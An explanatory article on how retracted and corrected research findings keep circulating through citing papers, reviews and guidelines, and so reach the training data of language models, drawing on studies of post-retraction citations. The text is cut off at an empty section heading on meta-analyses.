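# Retracted and corrected findings that persist in language models through citing papers

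## Retractions, corrections and how a model comes to know a finding

When a published paper turns out to be wrong, fraudulent or otherwise unreliable, the journal can retract it, which means formally withdrawing it, or correct part of it. Papers that already cited it usually stay unchanged. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn much of their science from such papers, so a model can keep repeating a finding after the journal has withdrawn it. An *inherited claim* is one that a model repeats because its training text contained a finding that a journal has since retracted or corrected.

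### Notices and what they withdraw

The usual definition of retraction comes from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors. NISO, the US standards body for libraries and publishers, repeats it in *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), where a retraction alerts readers to an article so flawed that its findings "cannot be relied upon". The *retraction notice* is a separate publication that announces the decision. The paper itself normally stays online. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says in its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* that journals should keep a retracted article public, label it as retracted in the abstract, the full text and the PDF, and link the article and the notice to each other. Publishers take down the full text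 only rarely, for instance under a court order or to protect someone's privacy.

A *correction* changes part of a paper and leaves the rest in place. Cambridge University Press issues a corrigendum when the mistake is the author's and an erratum when it is the journal's, but not all publishers make this distinction. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM), which runs the PubMed index of biomedical papers, does not. Under NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, every correction notice counts as an erratum, and so does a partial retraction, which withdraws a single graph, table or statement. An erratum in PubMed may therefore correct a misspelt name or withdraw a result.

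For ICMJE, whether an error needs more than a correction depends on how it affects the article's conclusions. A coding mistake can make numbers wrong throughout an article and still need only a correction, provided the direction and implications of the results stay the same. If they change, the editor may retract the article, or may retract it and republish a corrected version if the error was honest and the underlying science appears valid.

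An *expression of concern* is an editor's warning that a paper may be unreliable, issued before a retraction or instead of one. COPE revised its retraction guidelines in 2025 and added separate guidance on these warnings. Editors should publish one if a credible concern will take several months or so to settle, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The matter may end with no change, a correction or a retraction. If nobody can resolve it, the warning can stand indefinitely.

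NLM accepts retraction notices from an author or the author's lawyer, the head of the department or laboratory that produced the work, and the journal's editor. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises COPE's grounds for retraction, which include unreliable or fabricated findings, plagiarism, duplicate publication, copyright infringement, unethical research, compromised peer review, undisclosed conflicts of interest and authorship that nobody can verify.

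Much of that list has no bearing on whether the finding is true. A plagiarised paper may report a sound result. When a journal retracts the second copy of a paper published twice, the first copy supports the claim as well as it did before. Even where the data are the problem, the notice concerns the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, quotes the notice with which *Nature* retracted a claim of near-ambient superconductivity, in which a material conducts electricity without resistance near everyday temperature and pressure. According to the notice, the paper "does not accurately reflect the provenance of the investigated materials", nor the measurements and data processing, and others had questioned its resistance data. These problems don't show that no such material exists, and they leave the question roughly where it stood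 before the paper appeared.

A retraction withdraws a paper's support for a claim without proving the claim false. Confidence in the claim should then depend on the remaining evidence, which may be strong or nonexistent. A model that responded to a retraction by asserting the opposite of the finding would be making another mistake. The label "retracted" is little guide to how far confidence should fall, since NLM uses it for both honest error and misconduct. The retraction notice is the most likely place to find the reason, but COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained to Retraction Watch that some notices contain little beyond the fact of retraction.

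In November 2026 the US National Academies published *Corrections and Retractions*, a long report on these practices. It concludes, among other things, that editors should judge a paper's reliability separately from any inquiry into who was at fault. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains that staff postponed the release by five days because some references gave the wrong first names for authors. Staff then checked every citation and found that the errors did not affect the relevance of the works cited, so the references needed only a correction.

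### The size of the record

The largest count of retractions comes from a database that Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, built. Crossref, which registers identifiers for papers, now distributes it. On 30 October 2026 the database held 73,519 records, including some corrections and expressions of concern. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, excluded those, grouped the remaining records by paper and counted 62,735 retracted papers.

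More than a fifth of them, 13,210, have a first retraction notice dated 2023, more than in any earlier year. *Paper mills*, businesses that sell fabricated papers to researchers who need publications, account for much of this peak. Mohasel Arjomandi counts 246 papers retracted for paper-mill reasons in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023. Hindawi, a branch of Wiley, made most of the 2023 retractions. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account of the trade, puts its total for that year at more than 8,000. Those papers had appeared earlier, so the peak reflects when the publisher retracted them rather than a sudden collapse in the quality of research.

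Mass retractions have continued since, on a smaller scale. One Sage journal retracted nearly 700 articles in April 2025, and Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) records the retractions at one Taylor & Francis journal in October 2026. For such batches, COPE wants each notice to state that the article belongs to a group affected by the same manipulation of the publication process. It also recommends that, before the notices appear, editors offer a new review to authors who had no part in the fraud. These notices also concern how papers got into print, and readers may learn nothing from them about any particular finding.

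Retracted papers are a small share of the whole literature. Mohasel Arjomandi followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023 that journals had not retracted by the end of January 2024. Over the next two years and nine months, journals retracted 4,323 of them, about one in 2,400. But the database records only what journals have acted on, and they do not act on everything. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 analysis of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers. Only 21.5% had received a correction.

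Journals are also slow to retract papers. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report on the National Academies' work, puts the typical interval between publication and retraction at about 2.4 years, based on Retraction Watch data. Nobody can work out how much of that delay is the journal's own, because journals seldom disclose when they first learned of a problem. The National Academies want most editorial reviews finished within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months. The whole interval matters for a language model, whoever is responsible for it, because the paper circulates as ordinary science until it is retracted.

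### Pretraining, parametric knowledge, cutoff and retrieval

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage in making a language model. Developers collect a large body of text, called a corpus, from web pages, books and scientific papers, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training minimises the sum over t of −log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce that sum. The formula does not account for whether the text is true, so a sentence that repeats a withdrawn finding counts as much as one that repeats a sound finding, unless the developers removed or marked it beforehand.

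*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state from its trained weights, without consulting a document. Models reproduce some passages word for word, but as Thelwall notes, they mostly learn associations from repeated exposure. A finding's content, the paper it came from and what later happened to that paper are separate associations, and a model may have learned any of them without the others. It can therefore state a result fluently and correctly, attribute it to the wrong journal, and give no sign that it was withdrawn.

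The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. The data also contains relatively little about the months just before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. Its copy of a web page may also be much older than the cutoff. Thelwall allowed for this when testing three models with cutoffs in mid-2024 by including only papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, which left a margin of at least nine months.

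*Retrieval* means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to read. A model with a search tool can in principle find a retraction notice from last week, whatever its training cutoff. The three models in Thelwall's test had no such tool, and were open-weights models, which anyone can download and run offline. Thelwall limits the conclusions accordingly, because the web versions of chatbots can look things up. But they may not do so for a given question, and a search may just as well turn up an archived copy from before the retraction, or a later paper that repeats the finding in good faith.

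### The path of a claim

A finding like the superconductivity claim typically reaches a language model through the steps below, which are not a history of that case. The original paper reports the finding with its data and methods. Other physicists cite the paper, often in half a sentence of an introduction that mentions a new candidate for superconductivity near room temperature. Any passage that reports or relies on the finding is *citing text*, and the sentence or sentences around the reference are its *citation context*. Review articles then condense the citing papers, and encyclopaedia entries, lecture notes and news pages condense the reviews, often without a reference. Developers gather all of this into a training corpus and use it to set the model's weights during pretraining. When someone asks which materials superconduct at room temperature, the model repeats the claim.

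A document has a *citation distance* of 1 if it cites the retracted paper directly, 2 if it cites a paper that does, and so on. The retracted paper may be only one of hundreds of documents in the corpus that state its claim. Most of them are at some distance from it, and many are outside the citation network.

A retraction notice enters this route at the start, and nothing ensures that it reaches the end. The labels and links that ICMJE prescribes are attached to the retracted article and its notice. Copies of the claim elsewhere stay unchanged unless someone revises them, and few authors who cite a paper after its retraction mention the retraction (5.4% of citation contexts in one biomedical count that Mohasel Arjomandi cites). COPE's grounds for retraction now extend one step further along the route. According to Science Editor's summary, they include a systematic review or meta-analysis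 (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) whose conclusions rely on content that a journal has since corrected or retracted. To apply this strictly, an editor would have to monitor the status of every study in every review the journal has published.

### Three cases

A model that asserts a retracted finding may be doing so for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which.

**The retraction came after the training cutoff.** This must be very common for recent science, given how long retraction takes. A paper published in January 2024 would typically be retracted around the middle of 2026. The training data of a model with an August 2024 cutoff would include the paper, and perhaps the first papers to cite it, but not the retraction notice. Mohasel Arjomandi found 4,323 biomedical papers that were retracted after January 2024, and all of those retractions would be missing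 from the data of a model whose cutoff was that month. Prompting can't recover a retraction that was never in the training data, so correcting the model's answers requires retrieval or a newer model.

**The retraction came before the cutoff but is rare in the data.** The corpus may hold a single notice, a label on one copy of the article and many repetitions of the finding that don't mention the retraction. The model could have learned of the retraction from this data but mostly did not. Thelwall chose papers with heavy social media attention to give the models the best possible chance, and they still failed to recognise most of the retractions. Rarity may not be the only reason. Thelwall suggests that the information may be lost, or may be stored in the weights in a form that the paper's title and abstract don't often retrieve. An outside observer can't tell which of these has happened.

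**The model can report the retraction but still asserts the finding.** When asked directly, Gemma 3, a Google model in Thelwall's test, correctly identified the superconductivity article as retracted, although it gave data fabrication as a reason, which does not appear in the part of the notice that Thelwall quotes. If the same model listed the finding as established when asked a general question about superconductors, it would have learned of the retraction but not used that information in its answer. Thelwall points out that this would be more hopeful, because a better prompt, or a multi-step system that asks about retraction separately, might get a safer answer from the same weights.

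Distinguishing these cases takes a date comparison and two questions. If the retraction notice appeared after the model's cutoff, the model could not have learned of it, though the boundary is uncertain for notices from the months just before the cutoff. For earlier notices, researchers need to ask the model about the finding and, separately, about the paper's status. If the model endorses the finding and does not recognise the retraction, it either has not learned of the retraction or cannot recall it. If it does recognise the retraction, it has failed to connect the retraction to the finding. Researchers who ask only one of the questions cannot distinguish these two failures.

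A *status check* looks up a cited paper's identifier in a retraction database, so it does not depend on what the model learned. The identifier is usually the *DOI*, a permanent code that publishers assign to each paper. But an answer that states a finding without citing anything contains no DOI to look up. A person or program must first do *claim tracing*, which means finding the studies that the claim rests on, and then check whether those studies have been retracted or corrected.

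## How papers go on citing retracted work

Papers that cite a retracted paper directly rarely mention the retraction, though they should be the first citing texts to do so. The retracted paper is in their reference lists, so the authors or the journal could check its status in seconds. Authors who wrote before the retraction could not have mentioned it, but nearly all of those who write afterwards also leave it out.

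### What citing authors mention

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, were the first to study this wording across a whole database. They searched about two million open-access articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers, for citations of the 7,813 papers that PubMed listed as retracted in August 2020. They found 48,134 citation contexts. Because papers take months to get through a journal, an author may have finished writing before the retraction notice came out. Hsiao and Schneider therefore counted a citation as post-retraction only if the citing paper appeared after the calendar year of the retraction, which left 13,252 contexts.

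They then searched the citing sentences for "error" and for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr", and searched the five sentences on either side for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr" only. They also identified papers that cited the retraction notice alongside the retracted paper, and checked the keyword matches by hand to discard phrases such as "withdrawal symptoms". If a paper acknowledged the retraction once, they counted all its citations of that work as acknowledging it. Even with this generous rule, only 722 citation contexts, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. If each citing paper counts once for each retracted paper it cites, the figure is 422 of 9,405, or 4.5%. The search would miss an author who called a study fraudulent without using any of the keywords, but it would take a great many such authors to change the result much.

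Retraction barely changed where in a paper the citations appeared. The share in introductions rose from 24% to 30% and the share in discussions from 28% to 31%, while the combined share in methods and results sections fell from 19% to 14%. The share of citing papers that mentioned the retracted work only once rose from 70% before retraction to 79% after. The typical post-retraction citation is therefore a single passing mention in the introduction or discussion, where authors tend to state findings as background. Million and Budd looked at the most cited retracted works in biomedicine and found that most citing authors used them to support an argument or borrowed their methods, without acknowledging the retraction.

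Earlier studies also found that few citations acknowledge the retraction. Most of those that Hsiao and Schneider tabulate put the share between 1% and 8%, and one of the oldest found five acknowledgements in 178 citations. The exceptions mostly involve notorious papers. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* covers the *Lancet* paper that linked vaccination to autism, which the journal retracted in part in 2004 and in full in 2010. It found that 38.2% of citing works from 2005 to 2010 noted the partial retraction, and 71.7% of those from 2011 to 2018 noted one retraction or the other. So authors can learn of a retraction and mention it, but few retractions get nearly as much publicity.

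### A falsified trial, eleven years on

The University of Illinois' *Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds* describes an earlier study, in which a team led by Jodi Schneider closely examined a single retracted paper. In December 2005 the journal *Chest* published a randomised trial of omega-3 fatty acids in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The trial reported that a diet rich in these fats reduced inflammation and improved patients' exercise capacity. *Chest* retracted it in October 2008, after the authors' university determined that one of them had falsified data. By 2020 nobody had published another trial with the same aims, so anyone who wanted to cite a randomised trial of this treatment had no other to cite.

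Schneider's team found 148 publications, in fourteen languages, that cited the trial between 2006 and 2019. Of these, 116 appeared after the retraction, allowing two months for the notice to circulate. The team could examine the relevant passages in 112 of them, and 107 (96%) did not mention the retraction. Three of the five that did were by members of the team. The other two were a survey of retracted drug research and a review from Cochrane, which specialises in systematic reviews of medical evidence.

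Of the 107 silent publications, 44 described the trial's methods or results. These matter most for an inherited claim because they repeat the falsified result itself. Some later publications took the claim from these papers without citing the trial. The citing works include two doctoral dissertations from 2019, the 2017 teaching materials of a European society for clinical nutrition, and a 2019 journal article from Elsevier, which had published the retraction notice in *Chest* eleven years earlier.

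Unusually, citations of the trial went up after its retraction. Web of Science, a large citation index, recorded seven in the two years before and fourteen in the two years after. Schneider thinks one likely reason is that it was the first supposed randomised trial on a question with very little previous research. But the retraction was acknowledged at a typical rate. Five in 112 is 4.5%, the same as Hsiao and Schneider's figure for citing papers across biomedicine.

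### How far citations fall

Silence about retractions matters less when authors stop citing the retracted papers, as many do. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with unretracted papers from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before the year of retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the controls. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 the year after that, a total drop of nearly two thirds. The retracted papers still received about two citations per paper in that second year.

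Most retracted papers are rarely cited after retraction, but a few go on to collect hundreds of citations. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 papers at random from about 53,000 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. Just over half, 212, had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The 397 papers had 2,210 such citations in total, with a median of one and a mean of 5.6 per paper, and a single paper accounted for 637 of them.

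Two other studies found that retraction had little or no effect on citations, but neither is strong evidence against a fall. According to *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, 30% of the retracted articles with any citations received more after retraction than before. These totals depend on how long each period lasted, and the study had no matched controls to show how many citations the articles would have received without retraction. The second study, a 2026 preprint described in Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*, covers 172 reports of clinical trials by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 and attached expressions of concern or other notices to 79 more. Citations of the flagged reports rose and declined in much the same way as citations of the rest. But the notices came five years after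 publication on average, about when citations of these trials were peaking anyway, and 23 retractions is a small sample. The preprint's authors think the result generalises because the trials appeared in 65 journals, but Schneider told Retraction Watch that she was less convinced.

A network model of how scientists hear of new findings suggests that news of a retraction should spread best when the paper's false claim is already widely known. In the model, people can hear of a retraction only after hearing the claim, because people rarely pass on a retraction to someone who doesn't know of the claim. The model also implies that a late retraction can persuade more people than an early one, because more people have heard the claim by then.

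In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025), Memon, West and O'Connor tested this prediction on 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. They matched each to unretracted papers with the same year, venue, discipline and number of citations up to the retraction. They then compared the number of citations the retracted paper received in the next five years (C_r) with the number for a match (C_m), using both the difference C_r − C_m and the logarithm of the ratio C_r / C_m. They needed both measures because each is biased. The difference exaggerates the effect for famous papers, because a paper that would have received 100 citations can lose far more of them than one that would have received two. The ratio exaggerates the effect for obscure papers, because one that loses its only expected citation has fallen by 100%, which hardly ever happens to a famous paper.

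On the first measure, papers with more citations before retraction lost more of them, and every comparison between groups was statistically significant. The pattern is weaker on the second measure. Among papers cited before retraction, the only significant difference was between those with one to eight earlier citations and those with more than 30 (p = 0.03). Well-known papers also get more online attention around the time of retraction, as the model predicts. Fame therefore probably makes a retraction somewhat more effective, but the larger drop in raw numbers is mostly what one would expect of papers with more citations to lose.

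The total number of citations to retracted work keeps growing. In *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, Cabanac and Weber-Boer counted 674 papers that cited already retracted work in 2005 (0.18% of the field's papers that year) and 13,927 in 2024 (about 1.4%). This rise is compatible with the fall that Mohasel Arjomandi measured, because the number of retracted papers can grow faster than the citations to each one decline.

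### Why authors miss the retraction

Most authors who cite a retracted paper seem not to know its status. Sharma and Khurana (2025), in *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications*, report a study in anaesthesiology and intensive care in which 89% of authors did not know they were citing retracted articles. They also collect explanations from earlier work, including saved copies, uncorrected versions on open-access sites, and retraction notices that journals and databases display poorly.

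A PDF that a researcher saved before the retraction won't show the retraction, and the researcher may go on citing it for years. Newly downloaded copies are not always marked either. *Visibility of retractions*, published in 2013, covers 233 retracted articles. Journals had marked 139 as retracted and deleted 42, and the remaining 52, or 22%, were available with no mention of the retraction. A decade later, *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found a clear label on at least one public version of 98 of 120 retracted papers, though other copies of those 98 may have no label.

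The retraction notice may be no easier to find. Schneider's team looked for the omega-3 trial and its notice on twelve platforms in 2020, more than eleven years after the retraction, and found no full-text copy of the trial marked as retracted. On ScienceDirect, Elsevier's own site, a search for the trial's title returned the trial first and the notice 82nd out of 194 results. Google Scholar's default search did not return the notice, and Scopus, another large index, listed it as an erratum. Only one of eight databases reliably led from its record of the notice to the full text.

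Some authors cite a retracted paper without opening it. If they copy the reference from another paper's list, they never see the pages that could label the paper as retracted, and a single mention in an introduction requires little more than a copied reference. Hsiao and Schneider's counts can't show how many authors do this.

Reference managers could catch some of these cases. Zotero, for example, warns users about retracted items in their libraries. But the warning depends on receiving intact data from elsewhere. In a comment under Retraction Watch's story, a reader described downloading references to 47 retracted articles in bulk from Web of Science. The only sign of retraction was deep in the "article type" field, and EndNote, another reference manager, did not alert the reader. This is one person's experience, but the information was lost between two systems that were both supposed to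 handle retractions.

Journals could check reference lists before publication. ICMJE makes authors responsible for ensuring that they cite retracted articles only when referring to the retraction, and Schneider told the University of Illinois that it was "really rare" for a journal to scan the lists itself. OpenAlex marked 392 of Gracia's 397 papers as retracted, so the data for a basic check exist. Cabanac and Weber-Boer recommend checks both before and after publication. By their count, four companies (Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and Frontiers) own the journals that published just over half of the 110,492 papers that cited already retracted work between 2005 and 2024, so action by those four alone would reach many such papers.

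Better labels would help, but probably not enough. *Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) examined 238 documents that cited retracted articles whose publisher displayed a clear retraction notice. The vast majority still cited the articles positively, even when the reason for retraction was fabricated data. The study chose articles with more than ten recent citations, so its sample leans towards papers that researchers were still using. It still shows that a notice on the publisher's page is not sufficient by itself.

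### Emails to citing authors

RetractoBot, a program from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, emails researchers when a journal retracts a paper they have cited. The institute built it because researchers otherwise have to come across the retraction notice by chance.

DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, tested the program in a randomised trial. They assigned 7,958 retracted articles to a group whose citing authors would be emailed and 7,963 to a control group. The program delivered 246,749 emails in January and February 2024. The team waited three months for papers already in press to come out, then counted new citations of the retracted articles for a year. They found no significant effect on citations; the difference in citation rate between the groups was −0.007 (95%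 confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041).

The emails reached people who needed the information. Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions in their email. Those who replied may not be typical, but the figure is in line with the 89% from anaesthesiology. One possible reason citations did not fall, DeVito and colleagues suggest, is that alerts in reference managers were already having an effect. Another likely reason is that the emails went to people who had already cited the article, while many of its future citations would come from people who had not. The main outcome was also a count of citations, which would not show whether an author had begun mentioning the retraction or had corrected an old paper.

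Such corrections would matter most in systematic reviews and clinical guidelines, because doctors act on them. In another randomised trial, *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues examined how authors and editors responded to messages that their publications relied on retracted trials from one research group. They concluded that emails were not enough to correct the damage, and that journals should mark the affected publications until the authors resolve the problem.

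### The arithmetic for one paper

These rates all concern citations made after a retraction. A training corpus also contains citing text from before the retraction, and for many papers there is far more of it. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) give citation figures for a 2015 paper on TIGIT, a protein that regulates the immune response. They came across the paper because a chatbot recommended it. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data. Of its 529 citations, 60 came after the retraction.

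As an illustration, suppose that the authors of those 60 behaved like the average in Hsiao and Schneider's study:

- citations before the retraction: 529 − 60 = 469, none of which could mention it
- expected mentions among the rest: 60 × 0.054 ≈ 3
- share of all citing texts that mention the retraction: 3 / 529 ≈ 0.6%

Nobody has read the 60 papers to check. The 5.4% is a share of citation contexts, but McIntosh and Agrawal's totals most likely count citing papers, so 4.5% is probably the better rate. That gives 2.7, still about three. With numbers this small, anything from none to six would be unsurprising. The true figure may well be at the low end, because some of the 60 must have been in press when the notice appeared.

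Wakefield's retraction is much better known, but even if later authors citing the TIGIT paper had mentioned its retraction as often as those citing Wakefield's paper did between 2011 and 2018, only about 43 citing texts, or 8% of the total, would mention it. The other 92% would still report or rely on the paper without a warning. The proportions are similar for a study of soy labels and taste by the food researcher Brian Wansink, which McIntosh and Agrawal also discuss. It had 94 citations, 19 of them after the journal retracted it in April 2017. At the average rate, one of those 19 would mention the retraction.

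Almost nobody revises the earlier citations. Changing a published article takes a formal correction, which someone has to request and an editor has to approve. The authors usually haven't heard about the retraction. Those who have may reasonably decide that one sentence in an old introduction isn't worth correcting, and they will often be right, since their own results don't depend on it. The conclusions of a review, however, can depend on the retracted work. Avenell, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers*, studied publications that cited twelve trials retracted for misconduct, on subjects such as preventing hip fractures. They judged that removing the trials would change the conclusions of at least 8 of 23 reviews.

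## How a claim loses its link to the retracted paper

A review that cites a retracted trial names it, so a reader can look up the trial's status, but later texts often take the finding from the review and leave the trial out. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from anaesthesia. A systematic review published in 2006 compared droperidol, a drug against nausea after surgery, with a placebo. Eight trials recorded dizziness as a side effect, and the pooled risk was about the same in both groups (risk ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.40 to 2.54). Journals have since retracted all eight, so that comparison has no data left. In 2014 the Society for Ambulatory Anesthesia published a guideline that drew on the review. In a sentence that names neither droperidol nor any trial, the guideline states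 that "the safety of antiemetics is well established" and points to the amount of clinical data and its summary in "valid meta-analyses".

### What each step keeps and drops

Authors who cite a study directly usually keep its main claim and a full reference, which anyone can use to find the DOI. They leave out most of the methods and often the limits on the claim, and they almost never mention a retraction. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) describes a short 1980 letter about opioid use among hospital patients. By 2017 it had more than 600 citations, and fewer than 20% of the citing publications mentioned the hospital setting. Authors used the letter as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general. But all of those publications still listed the letter as a reference, so a reader who doubted the claim could check it.

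Authors who repeat a claim sometimes make it sound more certain and sometimes less. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) followed two claims through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Nobody has retracted these claims, but the study records how their wording changed between documents. Along 9% of citation paths, authors replaced a hedged figure, such as "30–40%", with an unhedged one, and along about 8% they did the opposite.

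The retracted paper's identifier usually disappears at the second step, when an author reads the citing paper instead of the original and cites what they read. *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* calls this secondary citation, or "amplification". The claim still has a reference, but its DOI now belongs to a paper that no journal has retracted, so a status check on the new reference list would find nothing wrong. Systematic reviews have to list every study whose data they pool, so the identifier is lost one step later, when someone cites the review. Critics usually object that such citations credit the wrong people, as in *Incorrect Citations Give Unfair Credit to Review Authors in Ecology Journals*, but the missing identifier matters more when the finding has been retracted.

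*Theory of citing* (2011) argues from repeated misprints that authors copy most citations of renowned papers from other reference lists. Copying a reference without reading the paper is a worse habit than citing a review one has read, but it does less damage here because the retracted paper still appears in the reference list.

The claim itself changes much less than its references do. Chen and colleagues used a language model to score, from 1 to 5, how closely a citing sentence matches the nearest finding in the cited paper. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cite the same claim from the same original, matched by year and field. In each pair, one paper also cites an intermediary that itself cites the original. Those papers scored 0.06 lower, a very small drop. The comparison covers only papers that still cite the original, so the drop may be larger among those that rely on the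 intermediary alone. *Theory of citing* gives a small example of errors passed on through an intermediary. Seven papers cite a work by Cole and Cole and also quote a passage from Ortega that appears in it, and six of them repeat all of Cole and Cole's distortions of the passage.

At the third step, a guideline, textbook or web page presents the finding as settled knowledge, sometimes as advice, and often drops the last remaining reference. Puy and colleagues found that policy documents rarely cite a source for the irrigation figures. Where references do exist, between 60% and 80% of citation paths end in a document that has no supporting data or doesn't contain the figure.

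### One *Nature* paper and its citation network

In December 2012 *Nature* published a paper by Narayan and colleagues reporting that blocking a protein called SIRT2 prevents a form of programmed cell death. The journal retracted it in February 2014, after several groups had failed to reproduce the result. To find out how far the finding had spread, van der Vet and Nijveen (*Propagation of errors in citation networks*, 2016) used the Scopus index to collect every paper that cited the Narayan paper, every paper that cited those, and so on until they reached papers that had not been cited. The network contained 187 papers in March 2014 and 1,626 a year later. Only 57 of the 1,626 cited the Narayan paper directly.

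Van der Vet and Nijveen read all 57 papers. Of the 28 reviews among them, 27 stated the main finding as fact. Only two of the 57 papers showed any awareness of a problem. One called the result controversial, and the other mentioned the retraction. However, only about 20 could have appeared late enough to mention the retraction, because 37 were already in the network in March 2014. By March 2015, one of the reviews had 111 citations, more than the Narayan paper itself.

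Van der Vet and Nijveen could not read all of the nearly 1,570 indirect citers, so they searched Scopus for articles about both sirtuins (the family of proteins that includes SIRT2) and necrosis. Ten of the indirect citers matched, and none contained the finding. One linked SIRT2 to cell death but cited a paper outside the network as support. Van der Vet and Nijveen conclude that the finding did not spread beyond direct citers, probably because a *Nature* paper is easy to find and anyone writing on the subject would cite it. They suspect that a finding from an obscure journal would spread more slowly but lose its source more easily.

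The search was not very sensitive, however. It detected only 10 of the 57 direct citers, although nearly all of them repeat the finding. If it were equally likely to detect an indirect citer that repeats the finding, the chance of missing all *n* such papers would be (47/57)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until *n* reaches 16. So the result is compatible with as many as 15 indirect citers that repeat the finding, and with more if they mention it only briefly. It does rule out hundreds of them.

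The study also stopped 27 months after publication, which is early for a finding to appear in textbooks and guidelines, and it covers only what Scopus indexes. The US National Institutes of Health, where Narayan and most of the co-authors worked, published a notice in 2013 offering to license an invention based on the finding. Van der Vet and Nijveen found no sign that the notice had been withdrawn.

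### Harm by citation distance

A much larger study seems to contradict them. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research*, conclude that retracted papers harm indirect citers more than direct ones, and that the harm grows with citation distance. They took 29.75 million papers published by 2013, found those within six citation links of a retracted paper, and followed their citations for ten years. For each paper they calculated:

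harm = 1 − (citations to the paper ÷ mean citations to comparison papers)

The comparison papers come from the same journal and field as the paper and appeared within a year of it. A paper with half their mean number of citations has a harm of 50%, and one with more than the mean has a negative harm.

| Citation distance | Papers | Median harm, year 2 | Median harm, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110,611 | 10.7% | 40.1% |
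| 2 | 1,469,564 | 21.2% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 4,972,207 | 29.2% | 52.2% |
| 4 | 8,319,030 | 35.0% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 10,729,186 | 38.8% | 62.8% |
| 6 | 12,500,856 | 41.7% | 67.9% |

These numbers don't support the conclusion. A few papers in any journal collect a large share of the citations, which pulls the mean well above what a typical paper receives. Suppose a journal published five papers in a field, with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15 citations. The mean is 5 and the median paper has 3, so the median harm is 1 − 3/5 = 40%, even if none of the five has a connection to a retraction. Huang and colleagues give no figures for papers without such a connection, so we can't tell how much of the harm in the table comes from this effect. The rise over time may have a similar cause, since most papers stop attracting citations while a few continue to.

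The increase with distance probably reflects which papers fall into each group. Papers that cite retracted work directly are unusual. In biomedicine, Mohasel Arjomandi found that they had a median of 51 references, against 34 for other papers. Reviews made up 12% of papers with no retracted reference and 48% of those with three or four. Reviews tend to be well cited, so the direct citers' median is closer to the journal mean. At greater distances the groups include more ordinary papers, and the group at distance 6 contains 42% of the dataset. Its median harm should therefore be close to that of an ordinary paper, regardless of any effect of retractions.

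Huang and colleagues also repeated the analysis after removing duplicates, papers that their chains reached more than once, and the harm at larger distances grew. This fits the same explanation, because papers with few references are less likely to have a short path to a retracted one and are often little cited themselves. At distance 6 the median harm reached 100% by year 5, so at least half of the remaining papers had no citations that year.

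A fair test would compare each indirect citer with a paper of the same type, age and reference-list length whose chain of references does not lead to a retracted paper. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) used closely matched controls to study a different question, and found that after a retraction the authors' earlier papers lose an average of 6.9% of their citations a year. But even if indirect citers received fewer citations than their matched controls, that would not show that they repeat the retracted claim. Huang and colleagues did not examine what any of the papers say, and a paper that few people cite is unlikely to spread a claim far.

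### Retracted trials in meta-analyses

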